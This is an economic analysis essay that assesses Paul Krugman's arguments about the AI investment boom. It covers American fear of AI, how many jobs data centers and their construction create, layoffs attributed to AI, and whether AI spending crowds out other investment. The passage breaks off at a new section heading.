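Americans in 1999 were mildly hopeful about how computers would affect employment. Altman and colleagues report that 43 percent thought the growing use of computers at work would create jobs and 32 percent thought it would reduce them. Similarly, 39 percent expected computers to raise wages and 19 percent expected computers to lower them. In the Heldrich Center survey, 89 percent of workers strongly disagreed that a computer or other technology would replace their own job within three years.

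By comparison, 71 percent now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. Pew's question covers a longer period and names a different technology, but the gap of nearly 40 points is too large for those differences to explain.

The strong economy probably helped keep this fear down. The share of workers at least somewhat concerned about job security fell from 87 percent in September 1998 to 62 percent in January 2000. Living standards may therefore have made the technology seem less threatening, which is a different effect from the one Krugman has in mind. But most workers were still concerned about job security in January 2000, and hardly any of them thought a computer was about to replace them.

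Krugman's first explanation fits the contrast with the 1990s better than his new one. The people who built the internet mostly sold it as a useful tool, whereas AI executives have warned the public that AI might take their jobs and might kill them. The technologies that Americans disliked in the 1990s were the frightening ones. In Pew Research Center's 1999 poll, only 48 percent called nuclear energy a change for the better, 19 percent said so of nuclear weapons and 15 percent of the cloning of sheep. Those low scores had little to do with who was making money. When AI companies compare the risks of their product to those of nuclear war, they associate it with the kind of technology that the public rejected in 1999.

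It's hard to tell how much of today's fear comes from the warnings and how much from AI itself. An office worker who watches a chatbot write a passable report can see what might follow without hearing it from an executive. No one warned about the internet in this way, partly because it couldn't write reports.

### People in other countries are less afraid

Comparing the United States with other countries avoids part of this problem, because they are all reacting to roughly the same technology at the same time. Asia Times' *I love AI and why you should too* (2025) cites polls in which Americans were more frightened of AI than Koreans, Indians, Israelis and Chinese people. Europeans, who are not known for embracing new things, were also much less frightened than Americans.

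People in China and India are hopeful about AI, which fits the idea that people welcome technology when their incomes are growing. Europe does not fit, because Europeans are calmer about AI than Americans even though their economies have mostly grown more slowly over the past fifteen years.

The Asia Times article suggests that Americans may be biased by political unrest, social division, or a wealthy country's entitlement or distance from physical industry. Unrest alone can't explain the difference between countries, since South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and lost office over it, and Israel has had years of mass protests and war. Trust in government is a likelier explanation for China than for either of those countries.

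The suggestion that attitudes toward AI depend on distance from the industry is the most interesting one for Krugman's argument. South Korean companies make a large share of the memory chips in the hardware that American data centers import, so the AI boom brings Koreans exports and factory jobs. If Koreans are hopeful for that reason, they are responding to the kind of benefit Krugman says Americans lack. But Indians are also hopeful, and India makes few of these chips.

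The comparison also suggests that industry warnings do not fully explain the American mood. Newspapers in London and Seoul report what American AI executives say, but readers there seem less alarmed by it.

These comparisons can't establish why Americans feel as they do, because a handful of countries differ in dozens of ways and almost any explanation will fit some of them. Words such as "concerned" and "nervous" don't translate exactly, and people in some cultures give pollsters more positive answers about nearly everything. Online polls in poorer countries tend to reach richer, more urban people, who have more to gain from AI than their neighbors. A better test of Krugman's claim would compare people within one country, for example Korean chip workers and Koreans in other trades.

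### Krugman's 1998 prediction

Krugman himself was skeptical of the internet in 1998, when he predicted that its growth would slow drastically because "most people have nothing to say to each other". He was attacking the enthusiasm for Metcalfe's law, which states that the number of possible connections in a network rises with the square of the number of users. Krugman thought most of those connections would be worthless. He wrote that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy was "no greater than the fax machine's".

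Krugman has given two accounts of the prediction. In 2013 he said it came from a playful *New York Times Magazine* article written as if looking back from 2098. Snopes, a fact-checking site, found that it wasn't in that article but in one for *Red Herring*, a technology magazine, about why most economists' predictions are wrong. Krugman then replied that he must have written it quickly, had been trying to be provocative, and "got it wrong". Econlib (2014) also quotes him admitting he was wrong to doubt the coming productivity boom.

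Smith opens his reply to the September column by citing the 1998 prediction as evidence that Krugman has a "blind spot" about the value of new technologies. He points out that an economic boom driven by information technology was already well under way that year. He also cites a 2011 blog post in which Krugman wrote that American kitchens had changed little since 1957, and responds with a list that includes microwaves, food processors and induction stoves.

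Part of what Krugman said about the internet can still be defended. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* gives him some credit for doubting the internet's economic effect, but none for his forecast of its growth. In 2023 he argued that this effect had been disappointing, which Smith says depends on what one expected. Krugman (2026) returned to the point in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, writing that the productivity boom from information technology petered out "disappointingly early". An effect lasting about ten years is disappointing for the internet, though still far more than anyone claimed for the fax machine.

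Critics have used the prediction against Krugman for years on unrelated subjects. Business Insider's *Paul Krugman Responds To All The People Throwing Around His Old Internet* describes people passing it around to discredit his views on Bitcoin. It is equally irrelevant to most of the September column, because his forecasting record has no bearing on whether nonresidential construction is flat. One famous mistake is also weak evidence of a blind spot, since people remember it because it was wrong. To judge Krugman as a forecaster of technology, one would have to count his correct predictions too.

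Krugman's 1998 prediction about the internet matters more where he relies on his own judgment. He underestimated the internet because he did not see what ordinary people would want to do with it, and his September column leaves out what they do with AI. Smith's criticism is strongest here, and it is a reason to look for evidence about users before accepting the column's title. But the example is also awkward for Smith, because Americans judged the internet better than Krugman did in the 1990s, and most of them are now wary of AI.

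## Whether the AI buildout creates jobs

Krugman is right that finished data centers employ very few people for what they cost. But "hardly any jobs" is a poor description of the construction work, which by late 2026 was one of the few parts of the American job market still growing. Total construction spending, his main evidence on this point, was flat because a fall in other kinds of building offset a boom in data centers.

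### How few people work in data centers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counts data center jobs in a broader category, "computing infrastructure providers, data processing, web hosting, and related services". The category had 466,100 jobs in May, slightly fewer than the 467,500 in January and about 0.3 percent of all US payroll jobs. Krugman points out that the category has shrunk since November 2022, although the companies in it have been building at record speed.

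The decline is weaker evidence than it looks. The category covers any establishment that provides the infrastructure for hosting or data processing, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services*, which uses an older name for it. That includes companies that host other firms' websites or process their records, and job losses at those companies could hide growth at data centers. The category also leaves out many people who work inside data centers, because the agency counts guards and cleaners employed by a contractor in the contractor's industry. Starting the comparison in November 2022 also makes the trend look worse, because technology companies had just finished a hiring spree and were beginning to cut staff for reasons that had little to do with AI.

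The category's small size still supports Krugman's argument, although its decline does not. Even if all those jobs were in data centers and their number doubled, that would add about one job for every 340 existing American jobs.

Better evidence comes from places where companies have built data centers. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarizes work by the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, who linked about 1,500 data centers to county employment records from 2003 to 2024. Companies tend to choose counties that are already growing, so comparing these counties with the rest of the country would overstate the data centers' effect. Bahar and Wright instead compared them with places where a company had announced a data center and then canceled it.

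In the decade after a county's first large data center opened, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications. The percentages are large because few people worked in those industries to begin with. In a typical county, the increases came to roughly 100 to 200 jobs, and wages did not change. The telecommunications jobs appeared only around hyperscalers' own data centers, which need fast fiber connections and people to run the network, and not around buildings whose owners rent out space to distant tenants.

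Most of the data centers in that study are much smaller than the campuses companies are building for AI. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) collects what companies have said about some of the newer data centers.

| Project | Investment | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | $10 billion | Over 4,000 at peak | Over 300 |
| Amazon, northwest Louisiana | $18 billion | 2,250 | 750 |
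| Amazon, Mississippi | $25 billion | Not given | 2,000 |
| Microsoft, Pecos, Texas | Not given | Over 6,000 at peak | Hundreds |
| Google, Jackson County, Alabama (expansion) | $1.5 billion | Over 1,000 | Not given |

Companies that want a town's approval have good reason to give high job estimates, yet even their estimates include few permanent jobs. Meta is spending about $33 million per permanent job in El Paso, and Amazon $12.5 million in Mississippi. Most of the staff who remain after construction are network operators, cybersecurity specialists, maintenance workers and security officers.

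The industry gets much larger totals by counting people who don't work at the data center. An Amazon executive told Skinner that the company's data center investments had "supported" more than 270,000 jobs in the previous year. That figure includes jobs in construction, at equipment factories, and at local businesses where these workers spend their wages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, uses a similar method in *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026). It estimates that a 50-megawatt data center supports more than 5,200 jobs a year during two years of construction, and then 740 a year across the state for the 20 years it operates.

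Some of those indirect jobs are real, because a well-paid technician does keep a restaurant busier. But the Chamber's figures come from an economic model of one state, and a state can attract workers from other states, which the country as a whole can't do. When almost everyone who wants a job has one, many of the jobs such a model counts as supported by a data center would have existed elsewhere in the country without it.

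Some evidence on local economies is more encouraging than Bahar and Wright's. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, found lasting gains in employment and the number of businesses in places that got data centers. They used a shift-share design, which predicts each place's data center growth from its existing characteristics and national trends, and so leaves out growth that resulted from local events. The effect on construction was stronger in the short run. Data centers may therefore benefit the surrounding economy beyond the jobs they provide directly, but neither study gives a town much reason to expect thousands of permanent jobs.

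### Why flat construction spending proves little

Krugman anticipates the reply that the buildout creates construction jobs. He responds by pointing to total nonresidential construction spending, which rose quickly under President Biden, largely because of clean energy projects his administration promoted, but stalled under Trump.

To explain this, Krugman uses a breakdown of the cost of an AI campus in Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*. A campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 average American households use, costs roughly $8.2 billion:

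- $5.6 billion for computers and related systems, most of it for racks of specialized chips.
- $2.2 billion for the building and its fittings.
- $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure, such as substations and connections to the grid.

Only the last two involve much construction, and together they make up 32 percent of the total. Van Nieuwerburgh noted in an earlier draft of the same paper that the building accounted for a larger share of the cost of older data centers. A billion dollars spent on an AI campus therefore employs fewer builders than a billion spent on a data center did ten years ago. Most of the rest is spent on imported machines, according to Krugman, so the factory jobs are largely abroad.

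This breakdown explains why construction has grown less than AI investment, but not why it hasn't grown at all. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the buildout to average about 3.6 percent of national output a year from 2025 to 2032. A third of that would be 1.2 percent, slightly more than the roughly 1.1 percent a year he estimates for the whole electrification boom of 1905 to 1925. If spending on that scale is under way and total construction is flat, companies must be building less of something else.

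Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found that investment in data center structures roughly quadrupled between 2021 and 2025. Krugman's flat total combines that boom with a fall in other construction, so we can learn very little from it about how many people are building data centers. Whether AI spending caused the fall is a separate and harder question.

### Smith's case for the construction jobs

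Smith makes a simpler objection, that people who want to know about jobs should count them. Construction employment and construction's share of the workforce have both risen since the AI boom began in late 2022. The biggest gains have been in the trades that data centers need most. Construction workers' wages have also risen faster than prices since mid-2022.

Smith adds that all this happened while the Trump administration was deporting large numbers of construction workers. About 13 percent of people in the industry are in the country illegally. He argues that deporting them also costs some American-born workers their jobs, because a site that loses part of its crew has less work for the rest. He thinks this probably explains why construction employment stopped rising for a time in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Bubble Is Getting Closer to Popping* also argues that Trump's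 migration policies are making the buildout slower and more expensive, starting at the construction site.

Smith is right about what to measure, but some of his evidence is too broad to show whether the AI buildout creates jobs. Total construction employment includes people who build houses, roads and schools. A rise that starts in late 2022 also includes the clean energy boom, which Krugman credits to Biden. The 2025 pause comes in the period Krugman is writing about, and deportations are only one possible reason for it, since higher interest rates would also have discouraged house-building.

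The wage comparison has a similar problem because it starts in mid-2022, when inflation was at a four-decade high and had been reducing nearly everyone's real pay. Most groups of workers look better off when measured from that point. To show that data centers raised construction wages, Smith would need evidence that electricians did better than comparable workers in other industries. Bahar and Wright found no effect on local wages, although their data end in 2024 and cover more than construction.

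Smith's strongest point is about the trades. A general recovery in building would have helped roofers and carpenters as well as electricians, so rapid growth in the trades that data centers use most is a sign that data centers are behind it. Sen (2026), in *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market*, found the same pattern in October. Job growth in construction and manufacturing had picked up during the year, and essentially all of the net increase was in four industries tied to data centers, utilities and related infrastructure:

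- nonresidential building
- heavy and civil engineering
- nonresidential specialty trades, which include electrical and plumbing contractors
- the manufacture of electrical equipment, appliances and components

Conor Sen's finding supports Smith, because it shows the buildout creating jobs that appear in the official statistics. It also gives Krugman some support, because Sen calls the job market "stronger but narrower", and a worker outside the industries adding these jobs could reasonably feel that the boom was benefiting other people.

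### Goldman Sachs's estimate

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that by December Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, put construction jobs exposed to data centers at 319,000 above trend since 2022. That was up by half from 212,000 in June.

Goldman's figure of 319,000 people building data centers is an estimate, not a headcount. Goldman compares employment in the kinds of construction work that data centers use with the broader trend in construction, and attributes the difference to the buildout. The exposed group may therefore include an electrician who is wiring a hospital. A slump in house-building would also raise the estimate by pulling down the broader trend, even if the exposed trades hired nobody. This may explain some of the rise since June, because construction as a whole was not growing every month. Contractor's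 *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026) reports a small fall that month.

The estimate could also overstate how many jobs the buildout added. Unemployment in construction was 3.6 percent in October, compared with 4.1 percent across all industries, so there were few unemployed tradespeople to hire. Many of the people now building data centers would otherwise have been building something else, so the buildout moved them to different, perhaps better-paid, jobs without increasing the total. On the other hand, Goldman's figure covers only construction, so it excludes workers in American factories that make switchgear or cooling equipment.

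Even with these doubts, an estimate this large is hard to reconcile with Krugman's statement that "hardly any jobs are being created even in the short run". He concedes that the boom will create some construction jobs, and he recommends the economist Jared Bernstein's ideas for making them good ones. But he doesn't indicate that the number could be in the hundreds of thousands.

Krugman's claim about jobs per dollar has much stronger support. According to Lichtenberg, annual AI hardware investment in the United States is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of national output. The extra construction jobs in Goldman's estimate are about 0.2 percent of payroll employment. If AI investment supported American jobs at the same rate as the rest of the economy, the increase would have come with more than 3 million jobs. The comparison is rough because it sets hardware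 spending against construction jobs and leaves out factory workers and engineers, but those omissions are unlikely to close a roughly tenfold gap.

Krugman may also be right that no earlier boom created so few jobs for the money, but he compares only the spending. He gives no figures for how many people the railroads or the telephone companies employed per dollar.

Each construction job ends when the building is finished. Meta's project in El Paso will go from more than 4,000 workers to a little over 300. This is a serious drawback for a town, especially if it has built housing or roads for workers who then leave. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Skinner that companies like to hire locally but bring in people from elsewhere when they can't find the workers they need, so some of the wages also leave town.

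Nationally, the construction work lasts as long as companies keep starting new data centers, because an electrician can go from one site to the next. Van Nieuwerburgh expects projects totaling 183 gigawatts to be finished by 2032, with another 118 gigawatts after that. If those projections are right, the work could occupy a large part of someone's career. But many construction workers will be looking for jobs at the same time if investors stop funding the projects before then.

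By November, the job market had come to rely on this work. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs, not a loss of 6,000, though unemployment still fell to 4 percent. Lichtenberg reports that nonresidential specialty trade contractors added 8,800 jobs. Makers of fabricated metals and of computer and electronic products together added another 6,500. Without those gains, the country would have lost about 21,000 jobs. Ariane Curtis, an economist at Capital Economics, called employment related to the data center buildout the "one area which continues to be a bright spot".

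One month's figures don't prove much. These changes are all smaller than the survey's usual margin of error, the government had just lowered its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000, and specialty contractors also work on offices and hospitals. But the November report fits what Sen found in October and the increase in Goldman's estimate since June, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the boom creates almost no work.

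### Jobs that AI may be removing

For most people, the buildout's effect on employment matters less than whether AI will replace them at work. Goldman counts 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 in which the company named AI as the reason, or about 5,000 a month. The Labor Department counted 1.6 million layoffs of all kinds in September, most of which never make the news. At that rate, companies publicly blame AI for roughly one layoff in 300.

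Companies' explanations are a poor guide to how many jobs are lost to AI, and could make the count too low or too high. A firm that stops hiring junior staff, or lets a team shrink as people leave, makes no announcement, so those jobs aren't counted. But a firm in trouble may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. A company can also cut staff to pay for AI before AI is able to do their work. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm tracks layoff announcements, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI.

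The reasons companies give also change quickly. In May, Challenger's firm, which counts only announced job cuts, recorded 38,579 attributed to AI, about 40 percent of that month's total. In October it recorded 1,265, the fewest of the year. Much of the drop must come from the timing of a few large announcements or from what companies chose to blame, since AI did not become far less able to replace people over the summer.

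Goldman has also estimated the effect with a model, which can capture hiring that never happened. As of June, it estimated that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, net of the jobs AI creates there. The bank sees the effect in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. It also finds that, outside manufacturing, industries that have adopted more AI tend to have weaker job growth. The link is statistically significant but doesn't prove that AI is the cause. Technology companies, for instance, adopted AI early but had also hired too many people during the pandemic.

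So far the effect on jobs has appeared mainly as a lack of openings. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest level on record. Employers were also hiring slowly, at 3.4 percent of payrolls in September. This kind of market favors people who already have work over those looking for their first job. Unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for all technology workers. The students who booed Eric Schmidt in May were about to look for work in that market.

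The 319,000 construction jobs and the 208,000 layoffs measure different things, so the difference of 111,000 is not the number of jobs AI has created. The construction figure is an estimate of how many extra jobs exist now, compared with a trend. The layoff figure is the total announced over three and a half years, and many of the people who lost those jobs have since found others. The layoff figure also leaves out jobs that companies never advertised.

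The estimate of 11,000 a month is more comparable to the construction figure, because both compare employment with what it would otherwise have been. But it is the rate of loss at one time, and multiplying it by the number of months since 2022 would assume that AI reduced employment as quickly in its first year as in 2026. Even a reliable net figure would mean little to the people affected, since a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician.

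The two effects may not stay in balance either. Briggs estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9 percent of workers, and he finds that automation does limited harm when the economy is healthy but speeds up in downturns. A collapse in AI investment could cause such a downturn and would end much of the construction work, so Americans might lose the jobs AI created just as companies began replacing more of their staff with it.

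## Whether AI spending displaces other investment

AI spending has probably displaced some other investment in the United States, mostly in housing and other buildings. Krugman makes the much stronger claim that the money for data centers comes at the expense of investment in everything else. In October he estimated that this would reduce the demand for labor by the equivalent of ten million workers. That estimate is too high on the present evidence, because other investment has fallen by less than AI spending has risen, and there were other reasons for the decline.

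### How crowding out works

Crowding out is a fall in some investment because other spending has raised interest rates or used up scarce resources. Economists usually discuss it as an effect of government borrowing. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, applies the same reasoning to a surge in private spending:

1. Some companies decide to invest far more than before, and look for the money.
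2. Savers are already lending all they want to lend at the current interest rate, so the companies have to offer a higher one.
3. Other borrowers, such as a family buying a house or a firm planning a warehouse, now have to pay the higher rate too.
4. Some of their projects are no longer worth the cost, and they drop them.

AI spending displaces other investment only when the economy is near full employment. Nearly everyone who wants work then has it, so extra spending raises prices and interest rates more than output. When many people are out of work, new spending gives some of them jobs, and they save part of what they earn, which creates more savings to lend. Krugman points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, government deficits tended to cause "crowding in", because businesses invested more when the economy was stronger.

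The reasoning rests on an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

investment = domestic saving + net capital from abroad

Domestic saving is the part of national output that households and the government don't consume. A country can invest more than it saves only by importing more than it exports. It has to pay for the difference with net capital from abroad, which it gets by borrowing from foreigners or selling them assets.

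Suppose a country produces 100, consumes 83 and so saves 17. It gets 4 from abroad, which lets it invest 21, of which 1 goes into data centers and 20 into everything else. Companies then raise their data center spending from 1 to 3. Several things could happen:

- If saving and foreign capital stay the same, total investment is still 21, and other investment has to fall from 20 to 18.
- If foreigners supply 6 instead of 4, total investment rises to 23 and other investment can stay at 20.
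- If the country has idle workers, output might rise to 104. People who save half of the extra 4 bring saving up to 19, and other investment can again stay at 20.

The identity holds whatever caused the change, so it can't show that one kind of investment displaced another. If companies had canceled factories worth 2 because the government ended a factory subsidy, the totals could be the same as in the first case.

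The United States seems to have been close to full employment. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, writes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that when the boom arrived, inflation was already too high and the economy had reached full employment by the Federal Reserve's standards. Hiring has since stalled, but unemployment was still only 4 percent in November. Some crowding out is therefore likely, and the dispute is mostly about how much.

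### Krugman's evidence

The AI buildout needs an enormous amount of saving. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that it will take about 3.6 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the country's total output) a year, or $10.3 trillion in total by 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that railroads took 2.4 percent a year between 1865 and 1890, the interstate highways 1.6 percent between 1956 and 1973, and telecommunications networks 0.8 percent around the turn of this century.

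The projection has changed a lot in a short time. In March Van Nieuwerburgh expected spending of $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent of GDP a year. That estimate was based on data centers that companies had announced or planned, and companies don't build everything they announce. Furman put actual spending by the fall at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year.

Technology companies used to pay for nearly all of their AI spending from their own earnings. In the third quarter of 2025, the largest of them for the first time spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations, according to *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed blog Liberty Street Economics. Around then they raised more than $100 billion in new debt. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, predicts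 that they will rely increasingly on borrowing. Borrowing makes the competition for funds more visible, but spending from profits also competes with other investment, because companies could have paid that money to shareholders, who would have invested some of it elsewhere.

Krugman's main evidence is that since the beginning of 2023, business investment in information processing equipment and software has risen as a share of GDP while all other investment has fallen. Furman divides investment slightly differently and finds the same pattern. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

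Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, had noticed something similar in August. In the bank's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), he says that total private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, even though AI should have given companies a reason to invest more overall. Housing's share has fallen, and nonresidential construction's share has fallen by less.

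Investment can fall as a share of GDP without falling in amount. According to official inflation-adjusted figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Construction Rises 73.2% as Other Private Construction Falls* (2026), private fixed investment rose by about $510 billion at an annual rate between the second quarters of 2023 and 2026, while investment in information processing equipment and software rose by about $550 billion. The difference suggests that other investment barely changed in total and so shrank relative to a growing economy, though this estimate is rough because inflation-adjusted components don't add up exactly. That is a poor result for three years of growth, but milder than the "dramatic crowding out" Krugman describes.

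Krugman also explains why higher interest rates would hurt other investment more than AI. AI chips lose their value quickly, so interest is a small part of what it costs to own them. Suppose a chip loses a fifth of its price each year, a building loses a fiftieth, and the interest rate is 6 percent. Owning the chip then costs about 26 percent of its price each year, and owning the building costs about 8 percent. If the interest rate rises to 7 percent, the chip's yearly cost goes up by about 4 percent and the building's by more than 12 percent. A developer may cancel an apartment block over a 12 percent increase, but a hyperscaler probably won't cancel an order for chips over a 4 percent increase.

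Krugman finds that the technology boom of the 1990s did not displace other investment, which rose as a share of GDP. He gives most of the credit to foreign capital, which flowed into the United States in large amounts and in effect paid for the boom. The federal government also added to domestic saving by moving from deficit to surplus in 1998. It now borrows heavily, competing with home buyers and data centers for the same savings, so AI is not solely responsible for any shortage.

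Others had already made this argument. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, quotes an essay's claim that AI is partly causing the weakness in the rest of the economy. It also cites a January report in which Jason Thomas of the investment firm Carlyle suggested that data centers could absorb virtually all the private money available for new investment outside housing. Nothing close to that had happened by the fall, when other investment was still several times larger than AI investment.

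### What the construction figures can show

Crowding out should be easiest to see in construction, because buildings last a long time and data centers need many of the same workers and materials as other buildings. EconoTimes compares the Census Bureau's preliminary construction figures for August 2026 with those for a year earlier, both as seasonally adjusted annual rates.

| Private construction | August 2025 | August 2026 | Change |
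|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | $49 billion | $85 billion | +73.2% |
| Everything else | $1,658 billion | $1,570 billion | −5.3% |
| Total | $1,707 billion | $1,655 billion | −3.0% |

Data center construction rose by $36 billion while other construction fell by $88 billion. The direction of these changes fits Krugman's argument, but if builders had simply moved from other sites to data centers, the two amounts would have been about equal. Either higher interest rates caused the rest of the decline, or something other than AI did. The Census Bureau's figures also exclude the computers inside the data centers, which cost more than the buildings and which companies also have to finance.

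Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, replied to Krugman on October 19. He argued that these comparisons can't show how much other investment there would have been without the AI boom, EconoTimes reports. He named tariffs, uncertainty and fading subsidies as other possible reasons for the weakness.

Factory construction supports Tabarrok's argument. Furman finds that over the past year, nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13 percent after adjusting for construction costs. Factory construction fell by 22 percent, and office and warehouse construction fell by 13 percent each. Fading subsidies explain why factory construction fell so much more. The Biden administration had paid companies to build factories for semiconductors and clean energy, and a fall was likely once they had finished the subsidized projects. Higher interest rates don't explain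 the difference, because they should discourage all three kinds of construction.

Offices and warehouses are better evidence for Krugman, since few of them had such subsidies to lose. But many people still work from home, which reduces the need for offices, and companies had already built an unusual number of warehouses during the pandemic. Tariffs on steel and other materials would have made every kind of building more expensive, including data centers, but only the AI companies had a reason to keep building at almost any price.

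The same difficulty affects Krugman's comparison with the 1990s. That decade's technology boom coincided with falling budget deficits and no large increase in tariffs. If other investment did better then, more favorable policy may be part of the reason, along with the larger supply of foreign capital.

Tabarrok's objection doesn't show that crowding out is small. Without the boom, other investment might have risen, in which case the fall in its share of GDP would understate the displacement. To measure the displacement, economists have to estimate AI's effect on interest rates and on the supply of workers and materials, or simulate an economy without AI.

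### How far AI has raised borrowing costs

Goldman Sachs has estimated part of the effect and found it small. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) describes an August analysis in which the bank's economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle put AI investment at about $600 billion for the year. They calculated that the resulting surge in corporate debt had raised other companies' borrowing costs by 0.05 percentage point and had perhaps reduced non-AI investment by $10 billion, or one dollar for every $60 spent on AI.

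In a primer of October 4, Krugman argued that the AI boom was the main cause of soaring long-term interest rates in general, which also determine what people pay for mortgages. Goldman's figure covers only the effect of AI-related debt on corporate borrowing costs, and it predates the newspaper reports of soaring rates that Krugman relied on in October. Even so, $10 billion is far too small to match his claim that AI is displacing investment everywhere.

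The Minneapolis Fed's economists take a position between the two. In the bank's article, Cristina Arellano says that AI "definitely is" a force raising interest rates in the short and medium run, but that other changes in the economy were offsetting much of its effect. The article attributes the high level of current rates to the fight against inflation, and says the fall in housing investment was holding rates down. So AI spending and house-building may affect each other, since AI spending can push up rates and discourage house-building, while weak house-building leaves more savings for AI companies to borrow cheaply.

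AI also contributes to inflation. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board staff, found that prices had risen for software and for goods that data centers use directly, such as memory chips. Together these increases were large enough to raise the overall inflation rate, and higher inflation gives the Fed a reason to keep interest rates up.

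Some displacement doesn't depend on interest rates. Krugman mentions scarce electricity and the price of memory chips, which has hurt makers of cars and personal computers. The Goldman economists found that contractors earn more than twice the gross margin on data centers that they do on other projects, and have moved workers and equipment to them, according to Axios. They also found that AI displaces other technology spending, such as when a company cancels other software to pay for chatbots. Krugman's comparison between technology and everything else wouldn't show this, because both kinds of software count as technology.

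### Whether the boom is holding up the economy

Krugman's critics often have the opposite worry, that the economy would be in trouble without data centers. Smith lists effects on the wider economy among the benefits that Krugman ignored. He had made this case in August in his newsletter, Noahpinion. *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* was about proposals to pause construction. In it, he called data centers the main engine of US growth and warned that bans would put many Americans out of work and damage their retirement savings. His support has limits, because he thinks that AI could compete with people for energy in the long run.

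Economists cited by both Krugman's critics and his supporters have made similar claims. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School, "We’d basically be in a recession right now without data centers". According to Fortune (2025), Furman calculated in September 2025 that, excluding investment in data centers and information processing technology, the economy had grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of that year.

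Yglesias objects that this kind of subtraction is "not how a dynamic market economy works". One reason is that companies import most of the equipment, and imports add nothing to American output. Another is that, without data centers, interest rates would have been lower and some builders and lenders would have found other projects.

That second reason is crowding out, so Smith's argument and Krugman's weaken each other. If data centers had displaced other investment dollar for dollar, banning them would do the economy little harm, because the other investment would come back. If only data centers were keeping the country out of recession, the economy would have had idle resources without them, so they had little to crowd out. According to Axios, Rindels and Mericle concluded that people exaggerate both the contribution to growth and the crowding out.

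In November Furman replaced his subtraction with a simulation in FRB/US, a model that the Federal Reserve's staff have used for forecasting since 1996. Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom’s Impact*, recommended the analysis to readers who wanted "a more general equilibrium view", meaning one in which the rest of the economy responds to the boom.

Furman first measured how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction had risen above its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that companies import 75 percent of it, with shares ranging from about 90 percent for computers to about 10 percent for construction. He added this spending to the model and let the Fed respond as it usually does, by raising interest rates when output or inflation is too high. He then added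 the rise in AI-related share prices, which makes shareholders richer and leads them to spend more.

| Scenario | Effect on GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Buildout alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 point |
| Buildout and stock market boom, so far | +0.6% | −0.3 point |
| Buildout alone, levels off at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 point |
| Buildout alone, keeps growing by 0.5% of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 point |

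Imports explain most of the first result. Of the extra spending, which equaled 1.3 percent of GDP, about 1 percentage point went to imported equipment and roughly 0.3 to American producers. GDP also rose by about 0.3 percent, so further spending by the people who earned that money must have roughly offset the drag from higher interest rates.

In these results, the boom has added to American output and jobs, which Krugman doesn't mention. But the gain is small for so much spending, which is close to his original complaint. About half of the gain comes from share prices, so whether ordinary people benefit depends a good deal on who owns those shares.

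Smith's concern about retirement savings is stronger than his claim about growth. The simulation doesn't support his warning of a collapse. If the buildout ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth in Furman's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter point lower in the year after, without a recession. But a model estimated from past decades may not capture what happens when many investors lose money at once. Liberty Street Economics warns that the same insurers, asset managers and pension funds hold several kinds of AI-related debt, so a fall in its value could cause them losses on several holdings at once.

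Furman describes his model as "just one model, not the definitive truth." He left out any productivity gains from people using AI or from the new equipment itself. He thinks a small gain is beginning to appear but calls the signs "debatable", and Carollo and colleagues also found a small effect so far. Including productivity gains would raise the boom's estimated effect on output, and by more each year if AI keeps improving. The people in his model also form expectations from past patterns in the data, so nobody spends more because they expect AI to make them rich, or saves more because they fear for their job. The model uses broad national totals, so it is poorly suited to studying shortages of particular things, such as electricians or memory chips.

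### Whether foreigners are paying for it

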